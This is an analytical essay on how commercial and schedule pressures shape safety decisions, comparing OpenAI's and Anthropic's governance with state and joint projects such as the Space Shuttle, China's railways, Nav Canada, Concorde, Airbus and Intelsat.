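OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, but Altman said in a September interview that it would not do so that year. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that he called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given everything happening with safety, and said the company felt no pressure to hurry. If he meant it, a company that was losing billions of dollars gave up a chance to raise more because of safety. But its annual sales pace stopped growing that autumn, which would also have made a listing less attractive. Postponing the share sale also did not mean postponing models. The day before the interview, OpenAI had launched a version of ChatGPT for banks that ran on its new GPT-6 Astra.

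Anthropic did list, in November, with a different arrangement.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses four of seven, and the founders' votes decide the other three |
| Financial interest of the body with most power over the board | The foundation owns 26% of the company | The trustees have none |
| Written power to stop a release | The foundation's safety committee | No explicit rule that gives the decision to the board |
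| Public shareholders | None | Since November 2026 |

OpenAI's foundation could lose billions from a delay, while Anthropic's trustees would lose no money. But Anthropic's founders, whose votes fill the remaining board seats, own a lot of stock. There are meant to be five trustees, and the founders helped select the first ones. Kevin Frazier, an AI law specialist, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

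Neither company has tested its arrangement in a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023. If Anthropic's directors dismissed Amodei over a release, no clause in a charter would prevent the company's staff from threatening to move to OpenAI or Google, as OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft.

### Telling rivals from money

Since ChatGPT's release, competition and the need for money have grown together. By the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI was taking in more on an average day than it had expected for the whole of 2022, and it was still losing money. In the same years, Anthropic and Google became close competitors. The two pressures are now hard to tell apart. A company that falls behind finds it harder to raise money, and the lack of money puts it further behind.

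The years before ChatGPT make it easier to separate the effect of needing money from the effect of having rivals. OpenAI had no competitor for GPT-3, yet it was selling products 15 months after saying that it would not work on them. This supports the view that bills and investors can create commercial pressure without competitors. OpenAI seems to have brought forward the releases of DALL-E 2 and ChatGPT. It did so when rival products appeared or its executives expected them, and its finances had not suddenly worsened. This record suggests that OpenAI started selling products because it needed money, and that rivals had more influence on when it released them.

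There are only a few such episodes, and much of what is known about them comes from former employees and unnamed insiders. OpenAI also needed money in 2019 partly to keep up with Google. If it had been the only laboratory allowed to build frontier models, it might have managed on donations for longer by growing more slowly. A joint project that planned enormous training runs from the start would not have that option, and would face OpenAI's 2019 funding problem on a much larger scale.

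Internal messages would be better evidence than launch dates of whether the pressure to release came from rivals or investors. If executives deciding on a release discussed what Google was about to announce, that would suggest pressure from rivals. If they discussed when a funding round would close, that would suggest pressure from investors.

Lévesque found that financial interests prevailed under every legal form she studied, and OpenAI's history suggests how that can happen without anyone breaking the rules. The nonprofit had final legal authority throughout, but it relied on other people's money, another company's computers and employees who could leave. A joint project's governing board could have equally strong formal powers, but before relying on them, its members would want to know who could stop paying, who owned the data centres and where the staff could go.

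## State bodies told to serve the public and earn money

A government that owned the data centres, employed the staff and paid the bills could avoid most of what defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023. But governments often want their agencies to bring in money as well as serve the public, an arrangement known as a dual mandate. A postal service may have to deliver to remote villages and also break even, and a state AI developer might have to make its models safe and also repay the treasury. The risk is that it is much easier to see whether the organisation has met its financial target than how well it has served the public.

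### Why effort moves to the goal that someone measures

Schoolteachers face this problem when their pay depends on pupils' test scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, describe critics' fear that such teachers will drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Factory workers paid per item may also make more items of lower quality, or wear out the machines.

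In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker must divide attention between tasks. Suppose the head of a state AI project spends t₁ hours on sales and t₂ on safety. The government pays a salary plus a bonus of α₁ for each hour that shows up in measured sales and α₂ for each hour that shows up in measured safety. In the simplest case, the burden of the work on the head depends only on the total hours, C(t₁ + t₂), so one more hour adds C′(t₁ + t₂) whichever task it goes to. The head will work on both tasks only if α₁ = α₂, because otherwise moving an hour to the better-paid task raises the bonus without extra effort. If nobody can measure safety, α₂ is zero, and even a small bonus for sales leads the head to spend every hour on sales. A government that needs both would do better to pay a fixed salary and ask the head to divide the time sensibly.

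Real officials care about more than their pay, so few would abandon safety altogether. State agencies seldom pay commission, but an official who meets a revenue target may win promotion or a larger budget, which can work like a bonus. The treasury would see an AI project's revenue every quarter but would have no comparable figure for the chance of a disaster.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the measurable tasks to one person and the others to someone else. A state developer could pay its sales staff by results and its testers a fixed salary. This would achieve little if the head of sales also chose the release date, since that person would have a reason to cut testing short.

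### When the state covers the losses

A financial target puts little pressure on an organisation that faces no consequences for missing it. Around 1980, the Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term "soft budget constraint" to describe the situation of state firms that could spend more than they earned because they expected the government to rescue them. If the treasury always covered a state AI developer's shortfalls, running $5 billion short during a long test would give the developer no reason to release early.

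Kornai meant the term as a criticism. Managers who expect a rescue have less reason to control costs, and they keep asking for money to expand because they won't bear the loss if it fails. A soft budget constraint could therefore make an AI project's managers more willing both to wait before releasing models and to train larger ones.

Public ownership may also protect kinds of quality that a contract can't specify. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) compares a private contractor with a state employee who does the same job. The contractor keeps whatever it saves, so it will cut any cost that the contract lets it cut. If shortening tests saves $10 million but does $30 million of damage that nobody can trace, the contractor still gains $10 million. A state manager who keeps none of the saving doesn't have that reason to shorten the tests.

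The state manager also has less reason to find better ways of working, because the government can take the benefit of any improvement. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny therefore favour public provision where cost cuts could badly damage quality and where new ideas matter less. They apply this mainly to prisons, where a private operator might save money by hiring cheaper guards. Frontier AI meets only the first of these conditions, because cutting corners could be very harmful but new ideas, including ideas about safety, matter a great deal.

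A revenue target can remove the advantage they see in public ownership. If the government promotes the state manager for saving the $10 million, the manager's incentives start to resemble the contractor's.

### The Space Shuttle had to be safe and cheap

NASA, the American space agency, designed the Space Shuttle in the 1970s to carry almost everything the United States sent into orbit, including satellites owned by companies and foreign governments. In 1982 President Reagan made the Shuttle the main launcher for military and civilian government missions, and gave top priority to making it fully operational and cost-effective. That year NASA's head, James Beggs, told senators that safety, reliability and control of operating costs were all primary objectives.

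The Shuttle could be cheap only if it flew often. Suppose the launch site, workforce and spare parts cost $2.4 billion a year regardless of the number of flights. Each flight then costs $100 million if there are 24 a year, and $267 million if there are nine. NASA set its early prices in the 1970s assuming the costs would be spread over several hundred flights in twelve years, but by January 1986 the Shuttle had completed 24 in total. Customers paid much less than their flights cost. In 1985 Reagan ordered a minimum price of $74 million, in 1982 dollars, for a full cargo bay, starting in October 1988.

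NASA also had a competitor in Europe's Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979 and was carrying commercial satellites by the mid-1980s. Some of NASA's eagerness to please customers may therefore have come from competition, which makes the Shuttle an imperfect guide to how a developer with no rivals would behave.

On January 28, 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, devoted a chapter of its report to the launch schedule. An early plan had called for a flight every week. Nine flights in 1985 strained NASA, but that year it had 15 scheduled for 1986 and was still projecting 24 a year by 1990. Its two crew simulators could support only 12 to 15 flights a year.

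The commission traced part of the pressure to commitments to customers. These became a requirement to launch a certain number of flights each year, on time, and this "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns".

### How the schedule used up time for safety

NASA could have charged customers penalties for changing their launch plans, but it never did. When one customer asked to move its Westar satellite from December 1985 to the following March, NASA had to rearrange the cargo on four flights. After an engine shutdown delayed another mission, NASA moved that mission's commercial cargo to the next flight to satisfy more customers, and the next three or four flights were delayed. NASA seems to have valued customers' goodwill, and the appearance of a reliable service, more than the extra revenue.

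Each change took staff away from other work. Training was the last step before launch, so delays in earlier steps left crews less time in the simulators. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield told the commission that, without the accident, somebody would soon have had to "stand up and say we have got to slip the launch" because a crew was not ready. Some contract workers at the launch site worked 72 hours or more a week. Fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen minutes before a planned launch on January 6.

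NASA was short of parts as well as time. By early 1986 it had received only 32,000 of the 50,000 spare items it needed, after $83.3 million was cut from the $285.3 million that managers had requested for spares and related support. Technicians took parts from one Shuttle to repair another, and 45 of the roughly 300 parts that Challenger needed before its last flight came from other Shuttles. By the commission's figures, putting off $11.2 million of purchases in one year would cost $32.8 million over the next two.

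Losing a commercial customer would not have bankrupted NASA, but the agency could spend no more than Congress gave it each year. Managers repeatedly postponed buying spare parts to pay for more urgent things.

The fast schedule also made it harder to learn from experience. NASA held the formal readiness review for Challenger's last flight while the previous mission was still in orbit. That mission returned with damaged brakes and with erosion in the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas inside its booster rockets. Both findings came too late for the review, and an O-ring failure destroyed Challenger. An AI developer that releases a new model every month could have the same difficulty, since users may still be finding faults in one model when managers approve the next.

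### What the pressure explains about Challenger

The schedule doesn't fully explain the decision to launch. The Rogers Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed officials to go ahead. Challenger's main cargo was a communications satellite for NASA's own use, so no company was waiting for a delivery.

Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, had the clearest commercial motive. Its engineers advised against launching in the cold because the O-rings might not seal. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The commission concluded that they did so to accommodate a major customer. A joint AI project that hired companies to do its development could face the same problem even if it sold nothing itself, because the companies would want to keep the contract.

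The Rogers Commission reported with surprise that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff in many hours of testimony, and that no one had invited a safety representative to the conference call about the cold. NASA approved its own launches, and no outside regulator could have stopped the Challenger launch.

The Shuttle was also the country's main launcher, so the military and NASA's own scientists had few alternatives to it. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reproduces the commission's recommendation that the country avoid relying on a single launcher, because doing so had "created a relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate". A single AI developer's customers would have no competitor to turn to. If hospitals, ministries and companies all depended on it for better models, they would all press the same managers.

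### The pressure outlasted the commercial customers

In August 1986 Reagan took most commercial satellites off the Shuttle. If the pressure had come from the need to sell launches, it should have eased considerably. But on February 1, 2003, the Shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had hit Shuttles before, and managers had come to accept it.

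NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises the sociologist Diane Vaughan's finding that "production pressures" and a demand for businesslike efficiency were part of NASA's culture at the time of both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The board that investigated Columbia highlighted NASA's commitment to launch a major section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004. NASA had made the commitment to show Congress and the White House that it could keep to a budget and a schedule. Managers distributed a screensaver that counted down to the day.

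NASA had earlier hurried to meet a deadline even when it had no customers to lose. Its Centaur rocket stage was meant to ride in the Shuttle's cargo bay and send two scientific spacecraft towards Jupiter in May 1986. Missing the launch period would have meant waiting about a year for the planets to line up again. The Rogers Commission found that NASA had planned safety improvements for the military version of Centaur but, in its hurry, had left them off the two stages for 1986. After the accident, NASA allotted more than $75 million to improve those two as well.

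### China's railways borrowed to meet political targets

China's Ministry of Railways ran the country's trains, built its lines and regulated its own safety. Liu Zhijun became minister in 2003 and called his policy "leap-forward development", according to the China Media Project. He wanted most provincial capitals to be within eight hours of Beijing by train, and set 2012 as the date for a much larger network. MCLC's *Wenzhou rail disaster essay*, reposted from the New Yorker, describes crews and engineers laying track and revising blueprints in shifts around the clock to finish the first high-speed route by 2008. The World Bank (2012) found that China completed such projects much faster than almost any other country.

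The ministry paid for this largely by borrowing. It owed about 1.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2009, according to RANE's *The Ouster of China's Railways Minister* (2011), and 2.1 trillion by June 2011, according to China Daily's *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (2011). RANE reports estimates that high-speed rail would not make a profit for another 10 to 20 years. A private company with that outlook would have struggled to borrow so much, but lenders could expect the state to cover its own ministry's debts. This was close to the soft budget constraint that Kornai described, and it made fast expansion possible.

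On the evening of July 23, 2011, one high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou, killing 40 people and injuring 172. According to Railway Gazette, a fuse failed in a signalling unit during a thunderstorm, which stopped the system from detecting a train standing on the line. The control centre's display showed the track as clear, so a dispatcher let the next train proceed. After more than seven minutes, the stationary train started to move, entered a section where the detectors still worked, and reappeared on the display less than a minute before the collision.

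A safe signalling system would have shown danger when it failed. Han reports in the International Railway Journal that the institute that developed the equipment had not set up a formal development team or tested the equipment properly. The official inquiry also found that the ministry had allowed the equipment to be installed before it was sufficiently tested. That resembles an AI developer releasing a model before its testers have finished, though the report doesn't say that anyone at the institute asked for more time.

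### Deadlines, debt and corruption at the ministry

It's hard to say how much haste was to blame for the untested equipment. Yang and Cao (2012) report in *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?* that the government admitted it had expanded the network too quickly. The inquiry discussed whether rapid building had contributed to the faults, but Lincoln Daily News (2012) cites a report that found it unclear whether the speed had compromised safety.

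Corruption is another possible explanation for the crash. Police had arrested Liu before it happened, and the inquiry named him and the ministry's deputy chief engineer among those mainly responsible. Reason Foundation's *China High-Speed Rail Report Cites Flaws in Program Development* quotes a New York Times summary that mentions irregularities in the bidding for the signalling contract and failures by safety inspectors. A supplier that wins a contract unfairly may deliver poor equipment even when it has plenty of time.

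Liu's political targets for the network and his 2008 deadline probably drove the pace more than the need for revenue did. Opening a line sooner would have brought in fares sooner to help pay the ministry's interest, but fares from a line that would lose money for a decade could do little to repay the loans.

A shortage of money slowed the ministry down. Beijing Review's *Design Flaws, Mismanagement Blamed for Train Crash* (2011) reports that railway investment fell from over 700 billion yuan in 2010 to 469 billion in 2011. The government had tightened credit in the second half of the year, and the crash made lenders, who had tolerated the debt during the expansion, less willing to lend. Tight finance can slow a builder because it must spend before it can open anything. A state AI project short of money might likewise postpone its next training run while hurrying to sell the model it had already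 finished.

In a thesis on the Wenzhou collision, Dong (2012) found that the railway organisation seemed to have no clear policy on how to balance performance against safety. She recommended a professional safety authority at the highest level. In 2013 the government abolished the ministry, gave train operations to a state company and moved safety regulation to a separate agency. No comparable collision occurred in the decade after Wenzhou. This can't be due to the separation alone, because the ministry had already reduced train speeds and begun a safety overhaul in 2011.

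### A monopoly that may raise its charges

Canada's air traffic control service earns almost all its income from fees paid by airlines and other aircraft operators, and it has avoided the troubles of the Shuttle and the Chinese ministry. In 1996 the government sold the service for about C$1.5 billion to Nav Canada, a private nonprofit company with no shareholders. Aircraft operators have no other provider in Canadian airspace. Airlines, the government, staff unions and business aviation choose most of Nav Canada's directors.

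The law lets Nav Canada set its own charges, but only high enough to cover its present and future costs, including reserves. It must announce most changes in advance, and users can appeal to a federal agency if it breaks the rules. It also may not design a charge that encourages pilots to fly less safely to avoid paying. For example, a large fee for each weather briefing might tempt some pilots to fly without one.

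Nav Canada depends on passengers buying tickets, but these rules make its revenue more secure than that suggests. If traffic falls, it can use its reserves, borrow or raise its charges. A monopolist that already charges the most profitable price would gain nothing by raising it. Suppose customers would pay up to $15 billion a year for a service that costs $10 billion, and the law limits the provider to recovering its costs. If income fell $1 billion short, the provider could close the gap by raising its charges about 11%, and customers would still pay less than they were willing to.

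Nav Canada needed this freedom in 2020, when the pandemic grounded most flights. It raised its charges by an average of 29.5% that September. It also cut more than 900 jobs and studied whether to close control towers, so the rules only softened the shock. Transport Canada, the government department that regulates aviation safety, could review any reduction in service.

In *Air Traffic Control* (2005), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared air traffic control providers in Canada, Australia, Germany, New Zealand and the United Kingdom after their governments had put them on a commercial footing. It found no sign that safety had declined, though the data were sparse. Collisions between airliners are so rare that researchers must rely mainly on incidents in which aircraft came too close together.

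Air traffic control is an easier case than frontier AI. Controllers already knew how to do the job in 1996, whereas an AI developer keeps releasing products whose faults nobody has seen before. Nav Canada gains little by introducing a new system a year early, because airlines keep paying for the old one until the new one is ready. Its customers also want caution because, as with the American nuclear plants, those who pay for safety would suffer without it. An airline would lose aircraft, passengers and reputation in a collision.

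### Paying for public duties separately

Governments' standard approach to a dual mandate is to fund the public purpose separately and have the commercial part support itself. The OECD's nonbinding *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises*, revised in 2024, recommend that a state company with both kinds of work keep accounts that show the costs and revenues of each. They also recommend that the state fund and disclose the costs of public-policy duties, and that the part of government that owns the company be clearly separate from the part that regulates its market.

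If a government followed them, it might pay an AI project $500 million a year for safety testing and let the project sell its models to cover its other costs. Managers could no longer improve the project's finances by dismissing testers, because the project would lose the payment too. But the payment wouldn't cover sales lost during testing. If a six-month test delayed $6 billion of revenue, a manager with an annual sales target would still want to shorten the test. The government would have to adjust the target whenever testing took longer, or base it on something other than sales.

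Another difficulty with separate funding is that someone has to decide how much safety costs. A ministry that sets the payment each year can cut it quietly, as happened with NASA's budget for spare parts. Separate accounts would at least make such a cut visible.

There is little direct evidence that separate funding makes organisations safer. There is better evidence on separate regulators, but it comes from cases where other things changed too. When Canada sold its air traffic control, it kept the safety regulator inside the government, but it also gave the new company secure income. Taking commercial satellites off the Shuttle was an extreme form of separation because it removed most of the commercial duty, but NASA still lost Columbia.

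### Which conditions made the targets dangerous

The records of these bodies differ in ways that help to separate the need for revenue from other sources of haste.

| | Income from users | Promised dates or volumes | Outside regulator that could stop it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, 1986 | Some, with most money from Congress | 24 flights a year by 1990 | No | Challenger |
| Shuttle, 2003 | Very little | Station section by February 2004 | No | Columbia |
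| China's railways, 2011 | Fares, alongside heavy borrowing | Network targets for 2012 | No | Wenzhou |
| Nav Canada since 1996 | Almost all | None comparable | Yes | No known decline in safety |

Revenue alone seems a poor explanation for the accidents. Nav Canada depends on it most and has the best record, and the Shuttle programme had almost stopped selling launches by the time of the Columbia accident. All three accidents followed public promises about dates or volumes, made by organisations that judged their own safety. Because both conditions were present each time, the cases can't show which did more harm. The accidents also involved new or difficult machines, while Nav Canada took over a service that already worked. Four cases chosen for their interest are weak evidence about state bodies in general.

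Revenue did matter when a state body had promised prices that depended on high future volume. NASA's early prices made sense only if the Shuttle flew hundreds of times, which gave the agency a commercial reason to fly more often than its staff could manage. An AI project could face the same pressure if it sold members cheap access to future models and counted on enormous sales to cover the cost. It would then run short of money unless those models arrived on time and demand for them was high.

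A project that takes no money from customers can still rush to keep its promises. The US drug regulator sells no drugs, but its deadlines raise the same concern. If a treaty guaranteed each member a more capable model every year, an AI project would have a date to meet even if taxpayers paid all its costs. A project that sold access to its existing models might be under less pressure than that if it could raise its charges during a long test and had not promised anyone a successor by a particular date.

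## What member governments expected from Concorde, Airbus and Intelsat

Governments can afford to wait for a return on their investments, and three joint projects help to show whether they do. Britain and France built the supersonic airliner Concorde together, several European governments lent money to the aircraft maker Airbus, and Intelsat's members jointly owned its satellites. In each case, the backers expected customers to pay for the result.

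### A treaty with no way out

On November 29, 1962, Britain and France signed a treaty to develop an airliner that would fly at about twice the speed of sound. The treaty committed them to share the work, spending and sales proceeds equally (Heritage Concorde, *1962 Concorde Treaty*, 1962). Britain hoped to overtake the United States in aviation, according to *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage*, an article in the Kyoto Economic Review. Supporters of the project won over the British cabinet by arguing that the country's aircraft industry needed a project of this size to remain viable and could not afford one alone, according to a history from San José State University.

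The British and French governments expected Concorde's development to cost £150–170 million. The British Treasury doubted the estimates of cost and sales, but Britain signed the treaty before the Treasury had formally appraised them. The treaty set no maximum cost, scheduled no review and made no provision for cancelling the project. Ministers told the British Parliament that it had no break clause (Hansard, 1973) and no provision for one country to carry on alone (Hansard, 1974).

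Britain's new Labour government wanted to withdraw from Concorde in 1964 but found that it might have to pay heavily to do so. *A Treaty too Far?*, a study of the negotiations, explains that the agreement had the full force of an international treaty, unlike a commercial contract. People in Britain therefore argued that cancelling would probably cost more than continuing. Suppose finishing its half would have cost Britain another £200 million, while a court would have awarded France £250 million if Britain left. Finishing would then have been £50 million cheaper than leaving, even if nobody wanted to buy the aircraft.

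### What hopes of sales did to Concorde's timetable

The 1962 plan was for Concorde to first fly in 1966 and enter passenger service in 1970, according to The Engineer's *This week in 1962 supersonic civil air travel*. It first flew in 1969 and carried its first paying passengers in January 1976. Development cost just over £1 billion, about six times the first estimate, though high inflation accounts for part of the increase. The governments had expected the manufacturers to bear some of the cost, but paid all of it themselves.

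According to the encyclopedia article *Concorde*, an early forecast put sales at 350, and airlines took options on up to 100 aircraft. Britain and France built 20, including prototypes, and only 14 entered service, all with the two countries' own national airlines. The original cost estimate came to less than £500,000 per aircraft if spread over the 350 forecast sales, but the actual cost was more than £70 million for each of the 14 that entered service.

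Work on Concorde continued after most of the reasons for hurrying it had gone. The US Congress stopped funding Boeing's rival supersonic airliner in 1971, and Western airlines were not going to buy the Soviet one. In January 1973 Pan Am and TWA gave up their options on Concorde, and most other customers followed. The British and French governments kept going for another three years with no serious competitor and almost no market, although in July 1974 they agreed to complete 16 production aircraft and build no more.

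Commercial hopes caused some haste at the beginning, because they helped persuade Britain to sign before anyone had properly checked the figures. But there is little sign that they shortened the testing. Concorde flew more than 5,000 hours of tests before it entered service, six years late. When a member of Parliament asked about further safety tests in June 1973, the minister Michael Heseltine replied that the certification authorities had been "fully associated with this work" (Hansard, 1973). In the same answers, he said that the two governments had directly financed a sales tour of the Far East as part of the development programme. The governments were therefore trying hard to sell the aircraft while it was still being tested, but the people selling it had no authority to declare it safe.

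Hopes of sales can't explain much of why Britain and France persisted with Concorde after 1973. The treaty, the jobs and the money already spent are better explanations. Members of a joint AI project with similar terms might be willing to wait for its release and still find the project very hard to stop, even if they had lost confidence in what they were building.

### How Airbus repays its governments

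Airbus began as the same kind of project but shared the risk differently. In 1967 Britain, France and West Germany agreed to develop the A300, a wide-bodied airliner for short routes. Unlike Concorde, the project could continue without one of its governments. Britain's government withdrew in 1969, before the main spending had begun, and France and West Germany went ahead. The British company Hawker Siddeley continued to make the wings at its own risk, with German financial help.

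Governments have since supported most new Airbus models with repayable launch investment. A government lends money for development, and Airbus pays it back with a levy on each aircraft it delivers. The government may never recover the loan if Airbus delivers fewer aircraft than it forecast, but may go on collecting royalties if it delivers more. Under a 1992 agreement with the United States, this support could cover no more than 33% of a new aircraft's development cost, and Airbus had to expect to repay it within 17 years.

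Repayment per aircraft gives governments a reason to want many sales, but only a weak reason to want them early. Suppose a government lends Airbus €600 million and receives €1.5 million for each aircraft delivered. It needs 400 deliveries to recover its money, before interest. If the government borrows at 4%, a one-year delay to the whole programme would cost it about €24 million. If Airbus delivered only 250 aircraft, the government would lose €225 million.

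The loan terms also make a delay easier for Airbus to bear, since it owes nothing until it delivers aircraft. A bank would usually want payment on a fixed date. In 2010, a World Trade Organization panel ruling on an American complaint found that the governments had lent on better terms than commercial lenders would have offered. Boeing regarded this as an unfair subsidy. The same terms would make an AI developer less likely to release a model early to meet a loan payment.

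The panel also had to decide what the governments had expected in return for financing the A380. It reasoned that Britain, Germany and Spain had counted on exports, because Airbus could not repay them without selling many aircraft abroad. It therefore concluded that the loans were illegal export subsidies, but the WTO's Appellate Body overturned that conclusion in 2011. The legal dispute was about what the loans depended on, and nobody disputed that the governments would get their money back through sales.

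### Airlines shaped the A300, and governments shaped the A380

The A300 was named for the roughly 300 passengers it was supposed to carry. The governments had made their approval depend on orders from their national airlines, which did not want an aircraft that big. In late 1968 its designers reduced it to about 250 seats, which also let them use an existing American engine instead of waiting for Rolls-Royce to develop a new one. Air France then asked for a little more room, so Airbus lengthened the aircraft.

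Here the need for sales improved the product and removed an expensive source of delay. Concorde's sponsors might have learned something similar if the treaty had required firm orders before each stage of spending. An equivalent rule for AI would bar members from starting a larger training run until customers had committed to paying for the resulting model. This would prevent waste, but the project would also have to promise a product before anyone had tested it.

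Airbus sold hardly any A300s in 1976 and early 1977, and finished aircraft stood at its factory in Toulouse without buyers. A government deciding in early 1977 whether to continue would have had much the same evidence about the A300 as it had had about Concorde a few years earlier. Eastern Airlines, an American carrier, then borrowed four A300s for a trial and ordered 23 in 1978. Airbus eventually delivered 561 of the aircraft and became a successful company because governments had persisted, although the same persistence had wasted money on Concorde.

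With the A380, members' interest in jobs did more damage than their interest in revenue. Factories in France, Germany, Britain and Spain made different parts, a division that dated from the original partners' shares of the work. Workers assembled the sections in Toulouse, and each aircraft then flew to Hamburg to have its cabin fitted. Designers in Hamburg and Toulouse used different versions of the same design software. Much of the German-made wiring, about 500 kilometres per aircraft, did not fit when workers tried to install it.

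Airbus delivered the first A380 in October 2007, more than a year and a half late. In October 2006 its parent company expected the delays to reduce its profits by €4.8 billion over four years, and Airbus raised the number of aircraft it needed to sell to break even from 270 to 420. It delivered 251 before production ended in 2021. Germany had lent €942 million for the project and had reportedly recovered only about a third of it when Airbus announced in 2019 that production would end.

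Governments even became involved in the cuts that followed the delays. Airbus put off announcing its restructuring plan in February 2007 because the partners could not agree on how to divide work on its next aircraft, and the leaders of France and Germany discussed how to share the job losses fairly. Members that want contracts can evidently slow a project down, but a delay caused by wiring that doesn't fit does not improve safety.

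The A380 had to pass a safety test whose standard did not depend on the sales forecast. Regulators require an airliner's wing to bear 1.5 times the heaviest load expected in service. In February 2006, with deliveries already late, a test wing broke at about 1.45 times that load. Airbus had to strengthen the wing and satisfy the European and American authorities before it could deliver any A380s. Regulators had written the 1.5 requirement long before the A380 existed, so they did not have to choose it while customers and governments were waiting.

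### Intelsat wanted to start before the new cables

Intelsat is the closest of the three to a single developer. From 1965, American policy prohibited launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat, and Western Europe had no launcher of its own that could carry one. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how members put in capital, paid for the circuits they used and received a return on their investment. They could also win contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their companies offered a competitive price and quality. The treaty text kept by Aerospace Corporation (2021) gives Intelsat's prime objective as providing satellite capacity for public telecommunications "on a commercial basis".

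COMSAT, a private American company that the US Congress had authorised in 1962, managed Intelsat for its first 15 years. The law required COMSAT to set up a global system with other countries "as expeditiously as practicable" (COMSAT, 1978). Intelsat's founding members signed their first agreement in August 1964, and its first satellite, Early Bird, was in orbit by the following April. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969.

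Part of the hurry was commercial. Telephone companies planned to greatly expand the capacity of the transatlantic cables by 1966, after which fewer customers would need a satellite. Forethought reports that the American government wanted Intelsat running first, and pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it preferred satellites to cables wherever both were practical. So a satellite monopoly still had to compete with cables, much as a sole AI developer would have to compete with cheaper old models.

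But politics may have mattered more than cables. William Gilbert Carter, who worked on satellite policy at the State Department, said in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with William Gilbert Carter* (1985) that relations with the Soviet Union had created the sense of urgency. The United States was ahead in communications satellites and wanted credit for it worldwide. Both motives favored speed, so nobody can tell how fast Intelsat would have moved for commercial reasons alone.

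COMSAT introduced new satellites faster than its customers were asking for. In February 1968, the Federal Communications Commission gave AT&T preliminary encouragement for a new cable to Spain (Hyde, 1968, *In re Proposed TAT-5 project*). Commissioner Kenneth Cox wrote in an accompanying statement that COMSAT charged telephone companies $45,600 a year for half a circuit, while the existing cables needed about $28,000 to cover their costs and profit. He partly blamed COMSAT's habit of launching a new generation of satellites before it had paid for the previous one. The commission had authorised four generations in four years.

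Cox accepted the expense because American policy called for a global system quickly, and because later satellites might be cheaper. The regulator also protected COMSAT from the consequences by telling AT&T that the new cable's owners must use enough satellite circuits for the two to fill up at the same rate. If the cable was 60% full, the satellites had to be about 60% full too, even though they cost more. COMSAT would therefore get customers even if its service was the worse bargain. Its revenue was fairly secure, yet it kept up a very fast pace. Secure revenue removes one reason to hurry, but a government may still want speed for its own purposes.

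### Why Intelsat passed over the faster system

AT&T planned its own network of medium-altitude satellites. These would move across the sky, so the network needed dozens of them and expensive ground stations to track them. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres above the equator and stays over the same spot, so one can serve a whole ocean. The medium-altitude technology was further along in the early 1960s, and Forethought thinks AT&T's network would probably have been the fastest way to an international system, though it would have served mainly rich countries.

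The American government preferred the geostationary design because it wanted to reach developing countries, which could afford the simpler ground stations, and because the armed forces wanted stations they could move. Telephone users had reason to object to the noticeable pause in conversation, since a voice takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and down again, and the reply takes as long.

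COMSAT's own reasons were partly financial. It had raised $200 million, which NASA says was enough for a system of dozens of medium-altitude satellites. But it rejected an offer from AT&T and RCA to build such a system "for a variety of reasons, including costs". Marty Votaw, who worked on the early satellites, recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Marty Votaw* that a single high satellite had "very dramatic" cost advantages. Hughes Aircraft, which wanted to build the high satellite, suggested that COMSAT buy one and see how it turned out.

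The choice shows that a commercial project with political deadlines could turn down what looked like the quickest design. It is weaker evidence that the project was willing to wait, because Early Bird could start earning money by itself, whereas a medium-altitude system would have needed many launches before it could offer continuous service. Buying one satellite as a trial also let COMSAT learn, before it committed most of its money, whether callers would tolerate the pause. An AI project could similarly offer a new kind of model to a few customers before it built the computing capacity to serve millions.

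### A return of 16–18%, and members who owned cables

According to COMSAT's *Form 10-K* (1994), Intelsat set its charges to give members a pretax return of 16–18% on capital that other members or outside customers used. This return gave members much less reason to push for sales than its size suggests, because they were also Intelsat's main customers.

Suppose the members have invested $1 billion in the system and the charges for using it include a 17% return, or $170 million. A member that owns 20% receives $34 million. If it also accounts for 20% of the use, it pays $34 million towards that return and gains nothing. If it accounts for only 15%, it pays $25.5 million and gains $8.5 million. Every March, Intelsat adjusted each member's investment to match its share of recent use, which kept such gaps small. Most members therefore could not profit much from each other, because what they paid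 in high charges mainly came back to them as a return on their investment.

Intelsat's members could make money from their own callers. OECD's *The Reform of International Satellite Organisations* (1996) reports that European telephone operators bought circuits from Intelsat for less than $400 a month and resold them for more than $6,000. The difference had to cover ground stations and lines. Most of these operators had no competitor in their own country, so they had little reason to demand better satellites quickly.

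Many Intelsat members had also invested in cables, the competing technology. *Greater Coordination and a More Effective Policy Needed for International Telecommunications Facilities* (Staats, 1978) found that foreign telephone authorities typically controlled both their countries' cables and their satellite links. Their voting power in Intelsat depended on their investment shares. However, Intelsat's board tried to decide unanimously and seldom needed a vote, so a count of votes would reveal little about whether the cable owners tried to hold satellites back.

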